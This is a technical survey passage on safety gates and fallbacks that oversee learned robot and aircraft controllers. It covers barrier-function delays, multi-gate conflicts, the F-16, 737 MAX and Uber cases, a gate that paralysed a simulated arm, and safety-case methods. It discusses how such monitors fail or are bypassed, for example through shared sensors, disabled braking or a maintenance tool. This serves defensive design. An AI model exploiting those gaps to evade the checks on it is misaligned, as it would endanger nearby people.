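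For the warehouse robot, engineers could replace the assumed braking rate of 2 m/s² with a range from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s². They would need to check only the lowest rate, which reduces the safe speed at 1 metre from 2 to 1.90 m/s. The certificate then fails only if braking falls below 1.8 m/s², and η includes the probability of that happening during a mission.

Assumptions about people can matter much more than assumptions about brakes. If we assume the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s instead of standing still, the safe speed when they are 1 metre away falls to 0.96 m/s. Even then, the rule only ensures that the robot has stopped before they meet.

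### Sampling and delay

A digital gate holds each command for a whole cycle, so a barrier condition can become false between checks, as in the warehouse robot example. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) solve this in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* by requiring the condition to hold for every state the machine could reach during the interval, under any command. This requirement is cautious and may rule out every command near the edge of the safe set. The machine then uses its fallback, which is still safe.

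Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive three less restrictive conditions that still guarantee safety between samples. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their methods completed tasks that earlier methods did not.

Delay is a separate problem, because the machine keeps moving while its computer processes old information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, note that a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Suppose 0.1 seconds pass between the warehouse robot's distance measurement and the moment its brakes respond. At a steady speed v, the robot covers 0.1v metres before it starts to slow, so it can stop within 1 metre only if

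0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 1.

The highest safe speed is then about 1.81 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If the robot is still carrying out an earlier command to accelerate at 1 m/s² during the delay, the limit falls to about 1.71 m/s.

If engineers know the delay exactly, the gate can predict where the machine will be when the command takes effect and check the command against that prediction. Singletary and colleagues report that this restricts the machine much less than guarding against every delay up to some maximum.

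The gate's own calculation can cause the delay. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, consider a filter that needs up to T seconds to compute a command. The old command stays in force during that time, and the new one has to be safe for the state the machine will have reached by then. They therefore require every new command to satisfy the barrier condition with a spare margin greater than

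(a + b)T + κ.

Here a is the fastest rate at which the old command's margin can shrink, b is the corresponding rate for the new command, and κ is a small reserve that gives the filter time to start its next calculation. If the filter finishes early, it still waits until T seconds have passed, so that the command takes effect when planned. The required margin grows with T, and if the computer is slow enough, that margin exceeds what the actuators can provide. Engineers then need a faster computer or a simpler calculation.

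Smoothing a noisy signal also adds delay. *The Space-Time Transform* shows that a gate that relies on smoothed signals cannot enforce the exact boundary of the safe set. The error from smoothing is inversely proportional to the filter's bandwidth, so a filter that responds twice as fast halves the error but lets more noise through. Engineers can allow for the remaining error by moving the boundary inwards.

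The table shows how these effects combine for the warehouse robot when its sensor reads 1 metre. The person stands still except where noted.

| Assumption | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Everything exact | 2.00 |
| Distance reading up to 10 cm too long | 1.90 |
| Brakes 10% weaker | 1.90 |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 1.81 |
| All three errors together | 1.63 |
| All three, with the person approaching at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 |

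A gate designed for the conditions in the first row would let the robot drive more than three times as fast as is safe in the last. Improving the agent would not reliably prevent this failure, which is not caused by a change of agent.

### What the theorem leaves out

Wan and colleagues do not explain how to find the viable actions or how to produce the design-time certificate. Their theorem applies only to the safety rule that engineers wrote down, so it gives no protection against hazards that the rule does not cover. It also doesn't ensure that the machine is useful, because a gate that certifies nothing still satisfies the theorem by leaving the fallback always in control.

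The theorem assumes a single gate on the only path to the actuators. With several gates on separate paths, an action that one gate certifies may be safe only if the other gates act in a certain way. Wan and colleagues say their risk accounting would have to be redone for that case.

Two robots with separate gates can collide if each gate treats the other robot as a stationary obstacle. Suppose two warehouse robots are 1 metre apart in an aisle and driving towards each other at 1.5 m/s. Each needs 0.56 metres to stop, so the gap passes both gates' checks. Together they need 1.12 metres, so they collide even if both brake immediately. To prevent this, each gate could let its robot use only half of the gap, or a central gate could control both robots.

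Hobbs and colleagues describe similar choices for aircraft. In a nested design, separate gates check the mission plan, the waypoints, the guidance commands and the flight controls. Where gates at the same level might command different manoeuvres, engineers can combine them. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, for example, chooses a manoeuvre that avoids both the other aircraft and the ground. A combined gate gives better manoeuvres but costs much more and takes longer to develop.

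The alternative is to keep the gates separate and add a component that decides between them. In the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, this component deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can then verify and upgrade each gate separately, but the aircraft may break one rule while obeying another. If it is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, it may pull up first and cross the boundary. That may be acceptable over empty desert, but not if the boundary separates the aircraft from passenger traffic.

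## What have gates done in real machines and experiments?

Some gates have been in service for more than a decade. The clearest record comes from the F-16 fighter, where the agent is a human pilot. Two fatal failures are just as informative. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system intervened when it should not have. In Arizona, a test car whose designers had held back automatic braking hit a woman in its path.

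### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over the Arizona desert. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor in another jet shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the F-16 out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

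The instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, they settled the question only by watching the cockpit recording after the flight. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder than the system was already pulling, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Auto GCAS works much like the look-ahead gate on the warehouse robot. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, altitude and performance, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes over at the last moment when its own manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

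The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons, dogfight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and a sudden pull-up in formation could itself kill someone. Pilots can also switch the system off. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a study in which a pilot said that one mistake would probably lead pilots to do so. The system therefore waits until after the point where a pilot would have pulled up.

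This order suits an aircraft with a trained pilot who prevents nearly all collisions anyway. It would be a poor choice for the warehouse robot, because nobody is there to stop it.

Before the Air Force installed the system, its research laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery under conditions like those of the tests. Some problems appeared only after the system entered service, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still checking fixes for them.

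### What the saves can show

The published counts of saves have grown steadily, although several of the pages that give them are undated.

By May 2016, the Air Force had counted four saves by collision avoidance technology. Defence Blog reproduces a Lockheed Martin post with the count for May 2020, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* includes another save that July. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* gives Lockheed Martin's count about two years later.

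| Date | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 F-16s | Shapiro |
| May 2020 | 10 | 9 F-16s | Defence Blog |
| July 2020 or later | 11 | 10 F-16s | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| 2022 | 12 | F-16s and one F-22 | Popular Science |
| 2023 | 13 | 12 F-16s | Hobbs and Li |

In 2016 the Air Force used past accident rates to forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16 fleet's remaining service life. By 2023 it had saved nine more pilots and eight more aircraft. The system may be more useful than the Air Force expected, but the number of saves isn't enough to establish this, because some of those pilots might have recovered without help, and some might have flown closer to the ground because they knew the system was there.

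People also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science reports three incidents involving the F-22, which uses a simpler version of the system with a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the incidents Lockheed Martin doesn't count, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the sea at 9,400 feet per minute when an alarm sounded at 1,540 feet. The pilot pulled up without the automatic manoeuvre. At that rate the aircraft would have hit the water in about ten seconds, so the alarm may well have saved the pilot's life.

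A count of saves also leaves out emergencies in which the system fails to act, and occasions when it acts needlessly or makes things worse. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Twelve saves alone cannot support that figure. Even if no F-16 with the system had ever hit the ground, twelve successes in twelve emergencies would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

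A comparison of crashes per flying hour, with and without the system, would be stronger evidence. According to Shapiro, work on Auto GCAS stopped in the 1990s because of an accident study that left out flying hours. The programme resumed after Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, obtained the hours in 2003 and it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted slowly or were incapacitated.

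### The Navy's jets

The US Navy is now adopting an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). According to Navy budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that installation would begin on the Super Hornet fighter and the Growler, its electronic-warfare version.

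The older Hornets get a related system, which can move the flight controls but not the manual throttles. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights, including 16 over desert and mountains to check for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries. The testers found only minor anomalies and planned to start installing the system in early 2026. The 16 flights provide evidence about false alarms, which the save counts leave out, but so few flights can reveal only fairly common ones.

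The other difficulty is testing, as a Navy programme manager told Defense Daily in *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*: "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Hornet testers compared real recoveries with the simulator's predictions. If the two agree across many dives, engineers can use the simulator for dives too dangerous to fly.

### Garmin Autoland

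Garmin Autoland is closer to a fallback than a complete gate, because it does not check a pilot's individual commands. It takes over when someone presses a button or when the aircraft detects an emergency, then chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that it is available on more than 15 aircraft models, with one recorded activation in a real emergency.

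That activation happened on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. According to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too far. Autoland then flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

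Neither pilot had passed out, although Autoland's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation". AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains that the pilots chose to leave the system in control as a precaution. The ABC News report *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

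The flight shows that Autoland can complete a landing in a real emergency. But one success in one attempt is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%, so confidence in the system still comes mainly from its design, tests and certification. The mistaken radio message did no harm, but it shows that a machine can carry out the right fallback while giving the wrong reason for it, which could matter if rescuers or controllers acted on the report.

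### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS added its own commands instead of checking the pilots', so it was not strictly a gate. But it acted against the pilots based on its own estimate of the aircraft's state, so it could fail in the same way as a gate.

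Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to the final report on the first crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle at a time. On Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally.

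Each MCAS activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again if the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control.

The code did what its designers intended, but its estimate of the aircraft's state was wrong. The Cruise car that misjudged the position of the woman it had hit failed in a similar way. Boeing had also relied on the pilots as a fallback. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots in both crashes faced those alarms while the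 nose kept dropping.

When a danger is rare, even infrequent false interventions can do more harm than the useful ones prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft needs a protective system once in 10 million flights, and that a faulty sensor triggers it needlessly once in 100,000. There are then 100 false activations for every useful one. Even if the system always prevents a crash when it is needed, it causes more crashes than it prevents if over 1% of false activations cause a crash. Auto GCAS's first requirement, to do no harm, addresses this risk.

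*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the redesign. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to identify which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is reasonable on the 737 MAX because pilots can fly without it. A driverless machine has no pilot to take over if it loses its gate, so it needs a third source of information or a fallback that doesn't depend on the disputed sensors.

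### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s².

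The software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It therefore could not predict that she would cross the car's path, and it did not brake. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

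Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had responded at once. The car would still have hit the pedestrian, but at a speed that people are much more likely to survive.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could have served as an independent gate. Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself, partly because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the system switched on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

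That left the operator as the only working fallback. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep operators attentive.

Both Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS wanted to avoid needless interventions. Auto GCAS waits only while its manoeuvre can still prevent the crash. Uber's system waited a fixed one second, regardless of the distance left. At 44 mph, a car travels almost 20 metres in that time, so a sound gate with the same delay would have to add those metres to its stopping distance and brake earlier.

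Accident investigations like these can trace a failure to a particular sensor, line of code or management decision, which a count of the times a gate prevented an accident cannot do. They do not measure how often such failures happen, because investigators only examine cases that ended badly.

### A gate that stopped the robot

Researchers can test a gate by running the same agent with and without it. The comparison is useful only if it measures completed work as well as violations. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports a gate that removed almost all violations by stopping the robot from working.

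The experiment simulated a robot arm on five tasks and a pair of arms on a sixth. The researchers ran 50 episodes of each task with the gate and 50 without it. In every episode they inserted bursts of dangerous commands, such as moving too fast, heading for the edge of the workspace or pushing down sharply.

| Task | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Violations removed | Commands replaced with zero | Task success without / with the gate |
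|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Nut assembly | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pick and place several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

In the five single-arm tasks, a forbidden zone lay in the middle of the workspace. It was 26 centimetres wide, including its safety margin, and the arm had to pass through it to do anything useful. Whenever the arm was inside, the gate replaced the entire command with zeros. The violation counts alone would therefore make the gate look better than it was.

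The success rates are weak evidence that the gate paralysed the robot, because on all five single-arm tasks the robot also failed every time without the gate. Four of those tasks used untrained policies that moved at random. On the two-arm task, success fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of one episode in 50, which could easily be chance. The share of commands the gate replaced with zero is much better evidence, because no competent policy could work while losing 75% to 100% of its commands.

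The two-arm result has a different cause. The gate checked only the first arm's position, so it did not react when the second arm left the permitted area. It also did not account for forces between the arms. Even a correctly placed forbidden zone would not have fixed this, because the gate still would not have measured the second arm's movements.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the program never passed the arm's real position to the gate, which used a default position of zero. That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the gate blocked every command. Nobody noticed, because the program recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time but not whether the robot finished its task.

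The paper suggests two simple checks that would have caught these faults. Before using a gate, engineers can confirm that it allows a movement already known to be safe and useful, and that the position the gate receives matches the one the robot reports. These checks take little effort, but they don't prove that a gate is safe.

### Filters on real robots

Hardware trials test assumptions about things a simulator may get wrong, such as friction, delays and camera errors. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier filter on top of a learned walking policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot used its own sensors to find obstacles and avoided them indoors and outdoors.

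The filter relies partly on a model trained on recordings of the real robot under that walking policy. The model corrects for differences between the robot's actual movements and a simpler description of them. This makes the filter more realistic, but the robot might move differently under a new walking policy, so engineers would need to check the model again and perhaps record new data. The filter limits the probability of a collision but does not rule collisions out.

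Other researchers have tried filters for dangers that are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter on camera images to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. The same filter worked with learned policies and with a person controlling the arm remotely. These trials do not guarantee safety with every agent, because the filter learned both what a spill looks like and how the arm's actions lead to one, and it could be wrong about either.

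In hardware tests of the seven-joint arm described earlier, even the best method failed to keep the arm safe in a fifth of runs.

A useful trial would run the same agent with and without the filter, from the same starting positions, and report violations, completed tasks and interventions together. It would also need many more runs than most laboratories are used to. Supporting a claim of less than one violation in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without a violation. That is ten hours if each run, including the time to reset the robot, lasts two minutes. Supporting a claim of less than one in 10,000 would take 1,000 hours on the same robot.

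## What must a safety case for a gated agent show?

Hardware trials, braking tests and proofs each support only part of the claim that a gated robot is safe, and a safety case joins them into one argument. The argument starts with a claim about the whole machine and divides it into smaller claims until a test result, a proof or an inspection can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that connects them and circles for evidence.

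UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes its extension to driverless trucks. The standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but leaves the form of the case open, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. It sets no pass mark and no benchmark for road tests, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* explains. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

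The University of York's SACE method gives more help with building the argument. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe eight stages, each with a template for the matching part of the safety case. Their outline covers the machine's behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, because it will sometimes leave that domain by accident.

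### The case for the warehouse robot

The top claim might be that the robot hits someone in at most 10 of every million shifts, whichever driving policy the operator installs. Falling loads and battery fires would need separate claims. The collision claim depends on six others, and if any one of them is false, the robot could hit someone.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
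| The list of hazards is complete enough | Hazard analysis with people who know the site, compared with accident and near-miss records | A near miss of a kind not on the list |
| The rules cover the hazards | A link from every hazard to a rule, reviewed by someone who did not write the rules | A simulated accident in which the robot obeys every rule |
| The gate enforces the rules | Proof of the algorithm, checks on the code, timing analysis, fault injection | An admitted action that a rule excludes |
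| The fallback works from every state the gate allows | Emergency stops with different loads, floors and speeds | Stops that fall short of the assumed braking rate |
| Nothing bypasses the gate | Inspection of wiring and networks, attempts to drive the motors from every other connection | A maintenance tool that can turn the wheels |
| The robot respects its operating domain | Site survey, access rules, tests at the edges of the domain | A wet floor that the robot treats as dry |

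The first claim is the hardest to support. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation on a city street, so the evidence has to show that the search for hazardous scenarios was thorough. They describe each scenario as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, a robot approaches a junction, a pallet hides a crouching worker, and the robot keeps its speed.

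They also use guidewords, short prompts that make analysts consider how a component could go wrong. For a component that detects objects, "part of" means it detects only part of an object, "other than" means it mislabels the object, and "intermittent" means the detection comes and goes. Both driverless-car accidents described earlier fit these prompts. Cruise's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. The guidewords might not have led the companies to those exact failures, but they prompt analysts to consider these kinds of failure before anyone is hurt.

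The safety case must define the operating domain in enough detail to show what the sensors can miss. A definition that lists only "walls", for example, does not show that some laser sensors cannot detect translucent walls. The robot must also recognise when it is leaving the domain, often by indirect signs. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that takes its fast windscreen-wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. They also recommend a margin, such as setting a drone's software wind limit to 12 km/h when it can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h.

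A warehouse robot could detect a wet floor from slipping wheels, but only once it is on the wet patch. If water halves its braking to 1 m/s², a stop from 1.5 m/s takes 1.13 metres instead of 0.56. A robot that has kept only the dry stopping distance will hit the person. The operator therefore needs another way to support the claim, such as a lower speed limit wherever spills are likely.

The fallback claim is easier to support because the fallback doesn't have to do the agent's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. For the no-bypass claim, the best evidence is physical. If the only cable to the motor controllers comes from the gate, an inspector can confirm that by looking. A software permission is weaker evidence because an administrator can change it in seconds.

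### Verifying the gate

The proof that a gate's rule keeps the robot safe can be very short, but it only covers a formula, so engineers must still show that the program in the robot follows that formula. Hawkins and colleagues explain that formal verification covers every case in the model, which testing cannot do, but that engineers must justify both the model and the translation of each safety requirement into mathematics. They recommend combining formal verification with testing.

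A small programming choice can make a program unsafe despite a correct proof. Suppose a faulty sensor driver outputs "not a number", the value computers use for invalid results. In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether this value is larger or smaller than another always returns "false". A program that brakes when the stopping distance is greater than the gap will therefore not brake, whereas one that admits an action only when the stopping distance is no greater than the gap will block the action. The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so a proof about ordinary numbers applies to both.

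Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why neural networks cannot meet this requirement in the usual way. Engineers normally trace the code back to requirements and check which parts of it the tests have run, but nothing in a trained network corresponds to a particular requirement. A short gate program is much easier to trace. Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the fallback are simpler to verify than the agent. For the warehouse robot, the stopping-distance calculation is simpler to verify, but detecting a person in a cluttered aisle may not be.

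A safety case needs separate evidence that the gate responds on time. If the gate runs for a million cycles without missing a deadline, which takes about 28 hours at ten cycles a second, the rule of three supports a claim of fewer than three missed deadlines per million cycles. A shift has 288,000 cycles, so this still allows almost one missed deadline per shift. Engineers therefore analyse the longest path through the program on the actual processor, and add an independent timer that applies the brakes if the gate has not responded in time. If the timer works, a late response delays a delivery by a few seconds.

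In fault injection, testers deliberately cause faults and check that the machine stays safe. In their hazard analysis of the Have Leash flight test, Hobbs and colleagues list faults that testers could inject, such as the neural network sending the gate no command, or sending one too early or too late. For the warehouse robot, testers could also freeze the distance reading, repeat an old message, swap metres for centimetres and cut the power to the gate's computer. They should run each test at several speeds and distances, because a frozen reading is harmless when the robot is standing still. These tests can reveal weaknesses in a design, but they cannot prove it has none, because they cover only the faults someone thought of.

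### When part of the gate is learned

If the gate uses a neural network to detect people, that network needs a safety argument too. York's AMLAS method is for such components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages. The first defines the component's role in the system's safety, and the second turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network. The other four assure the data, training, verification and deployment.

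For the warehouse robot, "stop short of people" might become "never miss a person within three metres for more than half a second". At ten images a second, that allows five missed images in a row. The robot covers 0.75 metres in that time at 1.5 m/s, so the gate has to add 0.75 metres to its stopping distance. A worker half hidden by a pallet looks almost the same in all five images, so if the network misses 1% of images, the chance of five misses in a row could be close to 1%, rather than the one in 10 billion it would be if the misses were independent. The test data should contain continuous recordings of people crouching, lying down and standing behind goods, so that engineers can measure how long the misses last.

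AMLAS deals mainly with networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and it was not designed primarily for language models. A driving policy that learns by trial and error, or a language model that plans tasks, therefore falls largely outside its scope. This is another argument for a gate, because developers can then apply AMLAS, the most rigorous method for learned components, to the detector, which it suits, and keep the agent outside the main safety argument.

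The gate's safety rule may also be learned, as when a neural network supplies the barrier function h. Engineers then have to verify the rule after training. Formal tools can do this for small networks, and they sometimes reveal unexpected behavior. Cofer (2023) describes a formal analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

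The work of checking a learned function over the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the reachability grid. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that a single path through the space needs only about as many grid points as one variable does. They therefore verify the barrier function while the machine is running, and only in the region it could reach soon.

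Their monitor observes the machine every ε seconds. Each time, it computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach in the next

2ε + h

seconds, where h is here the warning time the fallback needs. It then checks the barrier function throughout that region and triggers the fallback if it finds a violation. The warehouse robot needs 0.75 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 seconds the monitor has to look 0.95 seconds ahead. Of the extra 0.2 seconds, half is for finishing the check and half is for the wait until the next result.

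Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result is reliable if the region contains every possible path and each check takes less than ε seconds. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, their monitor detected faulty barrier functions with little extra computation. With this method, the safety case must show that the monitor is fast enough and that the fallback is safe independently of the learned function, instead of showing that the learned function is correct everywhere.

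### Failures with a common cause

A safety case that multiplies small probabilities can be far too optimistic if failures share a cause. Suppose the robot has two distance sensors, and each gives a dangerously wrong reading in one shift out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same shift about once in 100 million shifts. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as dust or a software bug, both fail about once in 100,000 shifts. That is 10 in a million, which would use up the operator's whole risk budget.

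Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to look for shared causes of failure at every level of the design. In a gated robot, the most dangerous is shared perception. If the agent and the gate use the same camera, glare can hide a person from both, so the agent commands the robot forward and the gate approves the command. A shared power supply is another, although brakes that need electricity to stay released will stop the robot if the supply fails.

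Monitoring an agent with different kinds of sensors helps, but the monitors may still depend on each other. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Three monitors checked the aircraft's position, one using satellite navigation, one using conventional image processing and one using acceleration measurements. The researchers deliberately trained the network only on morning images. When they ran it in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. However, the image-processing estimate could reset the satellite monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor started from the better of the other two estimates. One bad estimate might therefore affect all three monitors, and a safety case for this design would have to rule that out.

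### A precedent from military aviation

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Bridging the Gap* how a gated neural network could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. These criteria assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. The paper replaces direct verification with an argument that the aircraft will stay within its safety constraints if engineers verify a barrier filter, along with simpler properties of the network and the aircraft.

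They examined two sections of the handbook and found only two criteria that a complex network could not reasonably meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. For both, they built an argument to support the claim that the combined system stays safe "even when the NNCS [neural-network controller] outputs an unsafe control input".

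The argument is that every command from the network passes through the filter, and that the filter sends only commands that keep the aircraft within its constraints. The filter does this if a reliable algorithm can solve its optimisation problem in time, engineers have derived a correct barrier function for each constraint, and some command always satisfies all the barrier functions together. Tests of typical and extreme scenarios support the claim directly, but cannot establish it alone.

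Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that a developer would have to supply. Their breakdown by type, which adds up to slightly more, includes 11 items of proof or mathematical analysis, eight on requirements and assumptions, eight on simulation inputs, six expert reviews and only one item of performance analysis and testing. For the barrier functions, the evidence includes a signed-off statement of each constraint, a table of limits for disturbances such as wind, and plots of the aircraft's response in extreme cases.

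This is a useful template, but nobody had yet used it to approve an aircraft. Because the design is abstract, the 51 items are work still to be done. The argument satisfies criterion 14.3.3 only in part, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. It also applies only while the aircraft carries out commands correctly and remains under the gated system's uninterrupted control. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Even so, their result suggests that a gate can fit into rules written before anyone planned for one, and that most of the effort then goes into checking models and assumptions.

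### Releasing the robot in stages

The warehouse operator could start by running ten robots for four weeks in aisles where a supervisor can stop them. At three shifts a day, that gives 840 robot shifts. If no robot hits anyone, the rule of three supports a claim of fewer than one collision in 280 shifts, a rate still far above the target of 10 in a million. This first stage can quickly show that a supporting claim is wrong, though it can't confirm the top claim.

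UL 4600 calls the measurements for this purpose safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading ones, such as how often one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. The paper also warns against including measurements unrelated to safety.

Suppose the safety case assumes that in at most one of every 1,000 encounters, the camera misses a person whom the laser scanner detects. During the first stage, the robots meet people 3,000 times and the camera misses 12 of them. If the assumption were true, we would expect at most about three misses, and the chance of 12 or more would be at most about 1 in 14,000. The scanner protected everyone, so the misses would not appear in accident reports. The claim about the camera is still false, and the operator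 should correct it before adding more robots.

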